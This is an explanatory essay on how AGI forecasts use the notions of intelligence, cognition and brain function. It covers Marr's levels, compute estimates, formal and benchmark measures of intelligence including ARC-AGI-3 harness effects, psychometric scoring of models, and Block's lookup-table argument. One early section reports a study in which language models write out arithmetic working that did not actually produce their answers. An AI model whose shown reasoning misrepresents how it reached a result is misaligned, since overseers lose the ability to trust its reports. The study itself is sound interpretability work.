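# Intelligence, Cognition and Brain Function in Forecasts of Artificial General Intelligence

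## What intelligence, cognition and brain function mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people on most cognitive tasks. The exact wording is disputed, and forecast dates depend on which wording is used. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, for example, defines AGI as AI that outperforms people on most tasks. People who forecast AGI's arrival often reason from the human brain, the only system that everyone agrees has such broad abilities. Their arguments involve three notions that are easily confused. Intelligence is how well a system performs across tasks. Cognition is the processing that produces this performance, and brain function is the biological activity that carries out the processing in people and animals.

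### One multiplication, done three ways

A pocket calculator, a schoolchild and a language model (a program trained to continue text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) can all give 408 as the answer to 17 × 24.

A typical calculator multiplies 17 by 24 by adding and shifting. It adds 17 four times to make 68, shifts 17 one place to make 170, adds that twice to make 340, and then adds 68 and 340 to make 408. A child doing long multiplication also gets 68 and 340, but recalls the smaller products from memory (seven fours are twenty-eight, carry two). The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the same problem in *Of 2 Minds* to show what mental work is like. A person first recalls the procedure learned at school, then carries it out step by step while holding the intermediate result in mind. The effort tenses the muscles, speeds up the heart and dilates the pupils until the person finds the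 answer or gives up. Kahneman also noted that people can see immediately that 123 and 12,609 are wrong, but need some work to rule out 568.

It is harder to tell what the language model does, because the steps it writes down may not be the ones that produce its answer. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, using two-digit multiplication in three small models. They prompted each model to write out two partial products and then the total. On some problems, they changed a partial product by up to nine in either direction while the model was still writing. If the partial products are 68 and 340, and the 68 is changed to 71, a model that is adding them should get 411 instead of 408. The researchers counted the model as doing long multiplication when the total reflected the change, and as recalling the answer from training when it did not. They then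 trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the two cases apart on new problems.

On 24% of problems for Qwen3-8B and 16% for Gemma 2, the written working added up, but the probe indicated that the answer had not come from it. Llama 3.1 more often had the opposite failure, and on 26% of problems its total depended on the written partial products but it added them incorrectly.

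In these figures, "recalled" is a leftover category, so it would also include failed attempts to add. Results from three small models also don't establish how the largest ones multiply. Other work suggests a similar conclusion, though. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) presents evidence that models process numbers digit by digit. It also describes a finding by Lindsey and colleagues that one model used two pathways at once, one for the rough size of a result and one for its exact last digit, which is not how children learn arithmetic. The same paper acknowledges that there is still no unified account of how language models do even basic arithmetic.

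### The three notions

Intelligence is how well a system achieves goals or learns new skills over a wide range of tasks. It is a property of performance, so an examiner can assess it by setting tasks and marking the results, without examining how the system works inside. A calculator easily beats a child at 17 × 24, but nobody concludes that it is more intelligent, because it can do almost nothing else. Researchers have proposed formal measures of intelligence, and there are commercial ones too. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) computes an "Intelligence Index" that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category.

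Cognition is the processing behind a system's performance, including perceiving, remembering, reasoning and planning. Two systems can get the same scores through different cognition, which is why Hong and colleagues had to alter the intermediate steps rather than only check the answers. Processing can count as cognition in this broad sense whether or not it is conscious or resembles a person's.

Brain function, also called neural implementation, is the activity of neurons and other cells that carries out cognition in people and animals. A calculator and a language model have no brain function, but both are implemented in silicon.

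### Marr's levels

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr drew a closely related set of distinctions that much of cognitive science still uses. He held that understanding a system that processes information requires answering three sets of questions, which Boza's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* reproduces from the book. At the computational level, the questions are what the goal of the computation is and why it is appropriate. At the level of representation and algorithm, they are how the system encodes its input and output, and what steps turn the input into the output. At the implementational level, the question is how physical parts carry this out.

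| Marr's level | Pocket calculator | Schoolchild | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational (the task) | Multiply two numbers | Multiply two numbers | Multiply two numbers, as one case of continuing a text |
| Algorithmic (the procedure) | Repeated adding and shifting | Long multiplication with memorised tables | Unsettled; sometimes long multiplication, sometimes apparent recall |
| Implementational (the parts) | Transistors | Neurons, plus pencil and paper | Transistors |

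Similarity of parts is a poor guide to similarity of procedure. The calculator and the child follow rather similar procedures despite being physically very different, while the language model may follow procedures quite unlike the calculator's even though both run on transistors.

The word "level" is slightly misleading. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that Marr meant three perspectives on the same system, not levels of organisation with wholes at the top and their components underneath. He wanted all three because he thought biology alone explains too little. In a passage that the University of Basel's *Towards a Computational Model of Reality* quotes, he warned that studying the anatomy and physiology of neurons in the visual system is not enough to understand why they behave as they do.

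Intelligence, cognition and brain function correspond only roughly to Marr's computational, algorithmic and implementational levels. Intelligence fits least well, because a computational description specifies what counts as doing one task, while intelligence concerns how well a system does a great many tasks. Cognition fits the algorithmic level fairly well. Brain function belongs at the implementational level, although neuroscientists who describe a circuit as "computing" something are already describing procedures rather than cells.

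The algorithmic level is also the one researchers most readily skip. In *Thirty years after Marr's vision*, Peebles and Cooper (2015) complain that some neuroscientists want to explain behaviour directly from the implementation, while some modellers describe only the task and its ideal solution. Something similar happens in arguments about AGI.

A system is human-level at a task if it performs as well as people do, and human-like if it uses the same kind of process. A calculator is far beyond human-level at multiplication but is not human-like. A language model that writes out partial products and then recalls the answer isn't human-like either, although its written work looks like a person's. The definition of AGI above requires human-level performance, and whether AGI must also be human-like is a separate question.

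### Measuring computation

Comparisons between brains and computers mostly use the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A FLOP count measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second.

Running compute is what a finished system needs to do its job, and training compute is what it took to produce the system. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly the speed Carlsmith gives for a $10,000 processor of the time, would classify an image in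 a ten-thousandth of a second but take about 28 hours to do the training, if it never idled. A computer that can easily run a system may therefore be far too small to have trained it. Training takes so much more compute because it consists of running the system many times and adjusting it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, trained on around five million games.

FLOP/s also measures only one dimension of computing power. A processor sits idle if the machine cannot store the data it needs or deliver them in time. Carlsmith mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the memory to store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

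### The brain, briefly

An adult human brain contains about 86 billion neurons and a similar number of other cells. A neuron receives signals from other neurons, mostly along branching extensions called dendrites. If the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions with other cells. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that drift across a narrow gap and make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Modellers usually represent the strength of that effect with one number per synapse, called its weight. The weight changes with the past activity of the neurons on both sides of the synapse.

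This picture has been connected with AI since at least 1943. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that year that a neuron is in effect a logic device, either on or off, and that networks of neurons can calculate. Their attempt to describe the nervous system produced the first artificial neural network. Real neurons are more complicated than this model. They also exchange slower chemical signals that act on whole groups of cells, and some have direct electrical connections. Non-neuronal cells called glia may also take part in the brain's computation.

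Neuroscientists know far less about what this activity is for. Carlsmith reports from his conversations with them that, outside the regions close to the senses and the muscles, nobody knows what task most neural circuits perform. This makes it very hard to judge whether a model of a circuit has captured what matters. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no one had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

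Better recording might not be enough either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied versions of standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor, and could observe and manipulate every operation. They found interesting structure in the data, but no meaningful description of how the chip processes information. This is close to Marr's point about anatomy, but here they could compare their results with a known correct explanation.

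### Two inferences and their missing premises

Two ways of arguing from brains to machines recur in forecasts of AGI, and they pull in opposite directions.

The argument from capacity is that computers can now perform as many operations per second as the brain, so they can do what the brain does. This assumes that somebody will have the right software by the time the hardware exists. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who made the best-known forecasts of this kind, were aware of this assumption. Moravec argued that computer power set the pace of AI, and Kurzweil gave a whole chapter to software. The disagreement is therefore over whether the assumption is true. Machine learning has changed this disagreement somewhat, because training turns computation and data into software that nobody would have known how to write by hand. If training works for most cognitive tasks, enough hardware provides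 much of what is needed to produce the software. But forecasts must then consider training compute, which can be a billion times the compute needed to run the trained system once, and forecasters still have to know which abilities each kind of training will produce. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that existing computers were already fast enough to match the brain, but added that this did not imply that equally capable AI systems would arrive soon.

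The argument from mechanism is that a machine cannot do what the brain does because it does not work as the brain does. The unstated premise is that only the brain's mechanism, or something close to it, can produce the ability in question. Calculators show that this premise is false for multiplication. For broader abilities, it needs a separate argument each time. Multiple realisability, the thesis that one mental process can run on different physical systems, bears directly on whether the premise is true.

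Differences in mechanism can still be evidence, though weaker evidence. A model that has memorised products instead of learning to multiply should do well on common problems and badly on rare ones, which a tester can check. In the study by Hong and colleagues, the models that more often both wrote coherent working and used it were also more accurate. Qwen3-8B did both on 58% of problems and got 76% right, while Llama 3.1 did both on 12% and got 35% right. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, but they illustrate how a claim about process can become a testable claim about performance.

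People who argue from capacity infer performance directly from physical parts, and those who argue from mechanism often reach the opposite conclusion in the same way. Both give little attention to the procedure that would connect the parts to performance.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

AI systems now do some expert work very well. During testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. But the systems' judgement lags behind their coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according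 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, and none met its standard for employees, according to Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

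## Intelligence as measured performance

Finding flaws in Firefox and failing Epoch AI's work tasks are both examples of performance. To judge a system's intelligence from its performance, researchers have to decide which tasks count, how much weight to give each one, and whether it matters how the system acquired its skill. They have made these choices in several ways without looking inside the system. The choices can greatly change the result. On one set of test scores, GPT-5 is either 58% or 24% of the way to AGI, depending on how the scorer averages them.

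### A sum over all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered some seventy definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, which Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

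The agent π is any rule that picks an action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that takes in actions and gives back observations and rewards. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justified this by Occam's razor, but some such weighting is also needed to keep the sum over infinitely many environments finite.

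Suppose there are only three environments and two agents. (Real programs would be much longer than these.)

| Environment | K in bits | Weight | Plodder's reward | Explorer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button always pays | 2 | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Two buttons pay in turn | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A maze hides a prize | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 1.0 |

Plodder scores 0.25 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.35. Explorer scores 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.28. Plodder is more intelligent by this measure, even though Explorer's plain average is higher (0.8 against 0.6) and Plodder scores 0 in the maze.

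On a reference computer with mazes built in, the maze might take 2 bits and the button that always gives a reward might take 5. Plodder's score would then drop to 0.13 and Explorer's would rise to 0.37, even though neither agent has changed.

Switching reference computers changes K by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This is usually offered as reassurance, because a fixed amount hardly matters for very complex objects. But here K is in an exponent, and most of the weight falls on the simplest environments, where a few bits make a large difference. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable agent, including one that always does the same thing, some reference computer gives it a score as close to the maximum as you like. On other computers, AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal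 of an intelligent agent, scores close to the minimum. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

There is no agreed test of naturalness that would let us reject such computers as perverse and use a natural one instead. In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness picked a tiny programming language and sampled environments from it, which also avoided the need to compute K exactly, something nobody can do. They ranked some simple learning programs this way. The test is usable, but every score depends on their choice of language.

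The sum also includes only rewards, so a giant table of stored responses could do well on it, as could an agent whose designers had supplied all the answers in advance.

### Skill against the cost of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or training on enough examples. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. His full formula is more elaborate, but it essentially divides the difficulty of generalising from what the system has seen to what it must do by the sum of its built-in knowledge and experience. Under this definition, a calculator's ability to multiply is not evidence of intelligence, because the calculator never learned to do it.

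Nobody knows how to measure the built-in knowledge of a large language model in bits. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are designed to hold that knowledge constant instead, by using unfamiliar puzzles that need only elementary notions such as objects and counting. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change and has to apply the same change to a new grid. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes these as measures of passive fluid intelligence, that is, reasoning about new problems without having to act. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games that people can solve without instructions. The player has to find out what the goal is as well as how to reach it.

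AI systems at first scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two very different scores for it, each obtained with a different harness, the program that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

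| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, notes that Astra with reasoning effort set to none in the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. In the Standard column, Astra also scores lower at low effort than with no effort, which suggests that the column measures both reasoning and the model's ability to leave itself good notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the harness's effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled once the harness retained its reasoning and turned on compaction.

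The human players kept their memories from turn to turn, so in this respect the adapter is closer to the conditions they played under. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it tests every company's model the same way and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with it. Both reasons are sensible. Chollet's definition doesn't settle which score is right, because it applies to a system but doesn't specify where the system ends. Scores from one column should not be compared with scores from the other. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW, which had also repeated it, points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's score.

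In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median for each level from those who finished it. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

This is what Chollet's definition calls for, with one large exception: the count covers only experience inside the game, while his denominator also includes everything the system learned beforehand. That includes Astra's training, which nobody has measured. It also includes a person's upbringing, but no person has read as much as a language model. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because ARC Prize's games are closed-ended and follow fixed rules.

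Scores have kept rising. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous winner, and that the best entry in the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%. But contestants build their programs for one known format, so the skill they achieve is close to the kind Chollet wanted to discount, which comes from built-in knowledge and training data.

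### What mental tests have in common

Psychologists approached measurement differently, starting with how people's scores vary. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. The same pattern appears in almost any set of mental tests, and the g factor is a statistical summary of that pattern.

Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and pattern puzzles. Vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.42 with puzzles. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a single unobserved variable that would account for all three correlations. This variable is called g, and a test's correlation with it is called the test's loading. If g accounts for the correlations, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary,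 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles fit, because 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that g accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary and 36% for puzzles.

Three tests are too few to properly check whether a single factor explains their correlations, because three loadings will fit almost any three positive correlations. With four tests there are six correlations and only four loadings, so the model can fail. One factor usually isn't enough to explain the correlations in a large battery of tests. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory therefore has three layers. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes them as g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and processing speed beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

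Every number in the calculation above is a correlation across people. If all thousand people had the same abilities, the correlations would vanish and the analyst would find no g, yet they would all still be reasoning and remembering. A person's g score, rather like a chess rating, is a position relative to other people and does not describe a process in that person's head. This is true even if g turns out to correlate with something physical, such as brain size, because that is also a correlation across people.

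Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) showed that the data can be explained without assuming a single cause, such as the quality of the brain's wiring, that makes people better or worse at everything. In their mutualism model, each ability starts with its own independent limit, and abilities help one another grow. For example, a good vocabulary makes it easier to learn from written problems, and practice at reasoning makes it easier to work out new words.

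A version with two abilities shows why this produces correlations. Each ability ends up at its own limit plus 0.2 times the level of the other. Solving the two equations makes each ability proportional to its own limit plus 0.2 times the other's limit. The limits are uncorrelated across people, but the abilities correlate because each depends on both limits. If the limits vary equally, the correlation is 2 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2²), or about 0.38. With many abilities, the correlations are all positive and yield a g factor, although the model contains no general ability.

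Mutualism is hard to distinguish from a common cause using test scores from a single occasion. Following people over time helps somewhat. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested nearly 800 adolescents and young adults twice and found that those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. But Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), who build on the same family of statistical models in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, caution that this kind of coupling is a predictive association and does not establish a cause.

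### Scoring machines on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses CHC theory as a checklist for machines. It defines AGI as AI with the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides these abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score. A score of 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
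| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored zero in its worst domain, long-term memory storage, where the tasks include recalling the gist of yesterday's conversation or applying a formatting rule that a user explained last week. Its next-lowest score was 3, for speed, partly because it was slow with images and sound. Its 4 for retrieval came entirely from fluency, since both models scored zero for avoiding invented facts.

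Developers work around the missing memory by giving a model a very long context, which is the text it can process at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that build on days or weeks of earlier work.

The total is an average and is unrelated to the g factor, since it isn't calculated from correlations. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. If memory storage had half the total weight and the rest were divided evenly among the other domains, GPT-5's score would fall to 32%.

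Nobody seems to have published a later score on this scale. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and Jolakoski and colleagues still used the GPT-5 profile to represent frontier AI that September. The 57% score therefore describes a model from before ARC-AGI-3 existed and doesn't show how far current AI is from AGI.

### Penalising the weakest domain

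In an average, high scores make up for low ones. A system could score 90% with no long-term memory, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Fourati instead uses a family of means that runs from the arithmetic mean, through the geometric mean (multiply n scores and take the nth root), to the harmonic mean (divide n by the sum of the scores' reciprocals). Low scores pull the mean down more towards the harmonic end. He computes the mean at every point in this range and averages the results.

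The table lists two imaginary systems, each scored in three domains, beside Fourati's figures for the real models. One imaginary system scores 60, 60 and 60, and the other scores 100, 70 and 10.

| Way of averaging | 60, 60, 60 | 100, 70, 10 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 60 | 60 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric | 60 | 41 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic | 60 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the whole range | 60 | about 41.5 | 7 | 24 |

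(Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point above the current published total.)

A missing faculty could plausibly hold back everything else, but the geometric mean depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. With that floor, the current GPT-5 profile, scored on a scale from 0 to 1, has a geometric mean of about 15%. With a floor of one hundredth, it is about 39%. No test can distinguish a memory score of one millionth from one of one hundredth, so the difference comes from the choice of floor. The geometric mean also rises steeply when a score near zero improves. In Fourati's example, a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 scores 30% on memory storage, which would raise the arithmetic mean only from 57% to 60% but the geometric mean from 15% to 54%.

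Fourati also notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version, are closer to his figure of 24% for the model than to 58%. This is weak support, because his figure and the ARC-AGI-2 results measure different things, and contest programs that are not presented as general have since scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-2.

The case of Henry Molaison counts against the whole approach. He lost the ability to form new lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, but when psychologists tested him in 1955, his IQ was 112, which is above average. He needed care for the rest of his life, but few people would say he had almost no intelligence. A measure that multiplies his abilities together would nevertheless give him a score close to zero. Such a measure may be a good guide to whether a system can manage on its own, but that is different from how intelligent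 the system is.

### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

Researchers have also run factor analyses on language models, treating each model like a person taking a battery of tests. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found positive correlations throughout and a strong general factor. Jikai Jin and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks. They argued that three capabilities explain the scores better, once the analysis accounts for many models being modified versions of the same base model. In their account, the capabilities form a causal chain from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematics.

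Language models have something like a g factor, but it probably means less than the human one. Models are not an independent sample from a population, since hundreds of them descend from a few base models. Scale is also an obvious candidate for a common cause of their correlated abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac among the researchers who found that AI capabilities correlate highly with the computation spent on training. A developer with more computing power and more text gets a model that is better at most things. That could produce a strong general factor whatever goes on inside the models, so finding one is no reason to think it is the same property as a person's g.

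The harder problem is whether a particular test measures the same thing in people and machines. Psychologists say a test works the same way in two groups if members with equal ability get equal scores on average, regardless of group. They check this before comparing, say, speakers of different languages. The check usually cannot be done for people and machines, because nobody has an independent way to tell when a person and a model have equal ability.

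Repeating a list of words is hard for people because they have to hold the words in mind after hearing them, so the task measures their working memory. A language model still has the list in its context and can look at it again. A perfect score therefore shows that the model can copy from its context, but it isn't evidence of a large working memory in the human sense. Speed tests can instead understate a model's ability, because a low score may reflect slow image-handling software rather than slow thought. Models may also have seen the questions in training, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword them.

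The structure of the test battery is also suspect, because factor analysis picks out only the abilities on which people differ. An ability that every healthy adult has in full would produce no factor, however important it was. A checklist drawn from CHC theory could therefore leave out something that people take for granted and machines lack. Hendrycks and colleagues did identify one such ability, remembering something of the previous day, which nearly every adult can do, but no one can be sure that it is the only one.

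Their score avoids most of these objections if it is read only as a measure of performance, showing how many tasks a system can do from a long list taken from human psychology. But Hendrycks and colleagues say they are testing for the underlying abilities that people have, and the human evidence behind CHC theory doesn't automatically support that claim about machines. Jolakoski and colleagues are more guarded when they use the same scores to compare machines with people. They call the result a calibration of their model and say it is not a validated psychometric comparison.

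### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues would prefer that evaluators stop trying to measure intelligence. They find three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: generality, that a system should do well at many tasks; stability, that some fixed set of tasks can represent all the tasks that matter; and realism, that a real property called intelligence produces the scores. They argue that evaluators need only generality, which they define as a model's expected performance on a task drawn at random from some distribution of tasks.

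Dhar and colleagues illustrate their position with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises average performance across all three sports and gets an adaptable robot. The second decides that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single quality serves all three games. The example makes the position clear but is weak evidence for it, because Dhar and colleagues decided how each robot would turn out.

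They also have data showing that models that score higher on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are not reliably the ones that users prefer on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. An "intelligence" benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to which model people will like. But popularity is not the same as ability, so comparisons with work tasks are more informative. Dhar and colleagues made a few of these, covering question answering, information extraction and coding, and found no model ranking that held throughout.

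The proposal is attractive in practice because an evaluator can add new tasks as models master old ones, without having to settle what intelligence is. But the expected score depends on the distribution of tasks, which somebody has to choose. Legg and Hutter's formula is also a weighted average of performance over many tasks, and Leike and Hutter objected that the weights decide the ranking. The same objection applies to this proposal, even though it drops the word "intelligence".

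Dhar and colleagues recognize that an average can hide a lot, so they add a second quantity, generality, taken from earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. They plot a model's success against task difficulty, calculate how widely the success is spread over difficulty, and define generality as one divided by that spread. A model that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it counts as general, while one with scattered successes does not. However, the measure can rate a weaker system as more general. Their formula gives a spread of about 0.29 for a system that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond it, and about 2.31 for one that solves every task up to difficulty 4, so the weaker system comes out eight times as general. The measure therefore makes sense only alongside another figure for how much the system can do.

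Realism is also harder to do without than they suggest. They support generality with a theorem from multitask learning, under which the bound on a model's error tightens by about the square root of the number of training tasks. The guarantee covers new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, but forecasters mostly want to know about tasks outside it, such as jobs that no benchmark yet includes. Average performance on familiar tasks gives no reason to expect success on these unless something in the system carries over to them. It needn't be a single quantity like g, since a handful of separate skills might be enough.

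## Cognition as the process behind performance

One practical reason to care about the process behind a system's scores is to predict how the system will do on unfamiliar tasks. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists care about the process for a more basic reason. They think a system could pass every test of performance without thinking at all.

### Block's lookup table

The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which describes a machine that holds a perfectly good conversation by looking up its replies. Block was arguing against the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Because human judges are easy to fool, he first considered a stronger version on behalf of the test's defenders. It drops the judge's verdict and defines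 intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. By "intelligence" he meant roughly the possession of thought or reason, which is closer to cognition than to a test score.

The argument runs as follows.

1. A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A large enough team could in principle list every one in which one party's replies are sensible. (Block suggests that they imagine what his Aunt Bertha would say.)
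3. A simple machine could store the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the person answers, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.
4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything.
5. The machine has no intelligence. Block puts it on a par with a toaster.
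6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

Most of the argument rests on step 5. Block supports it with the case of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly by passing each one's moves to the other. Nobody who knew his method would credit him with the moves. Block does not extend this complaint to every program that somebody wrote. He argues that a machine built to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, whereas a programmer thought of every joke in the table. But he adds in a footnote that a table produced by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent. His real objection is therefore that the processing is so simple. This makes the chess case a weaker analogy than it first appears, because the obvious complaint there is that the moves are somebody else's.

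In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects the argument. He holds that the machine's use of language, rather than its inner process, explains why it lacks intelligence. Block had tried to answer a related objection, that his machine only types, by extending the table to a robot. If the robot's senses can register only finitely many different inputs in a given time, programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of inputs.

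Block's table shows only that one kind of process is not enough for intelligence. It does not support the claim that a machine has to work the way a person does. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours, and he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

### The size of the table

Block used an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word English sentences. He assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure he admitted was arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. At the same rate, a five-minute conversation has about eight sentences, which gives 10¹²⁰ possibilities, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

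He also described a much smaller machine, a branching tree that stores just one reply to each thing the other person might say. The number of branches then depends only on that person's possible sentences, so a tree for a five-minute conversation needs (10¹⁵)⁴ = 10⁶⁰ branches. That is still far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, which is about 10⁵⁰.

Nobody will ever build the table, but Block replied that his argument doesn't require anyone to, because a definition of intelligence fails if an unintelligent system could satisfy it even in principle. Daniel Dennett pressed him to consider an amended definition that requires a system to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had already described avoiding that explosion as the task of intelligence. Block answered that accepting the amendment means accepting his point, since it is a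 condition on how the system produces its replies. He also thought the amendment was ambiguous. If the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some cleverly shortened table might qualify, and if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not.

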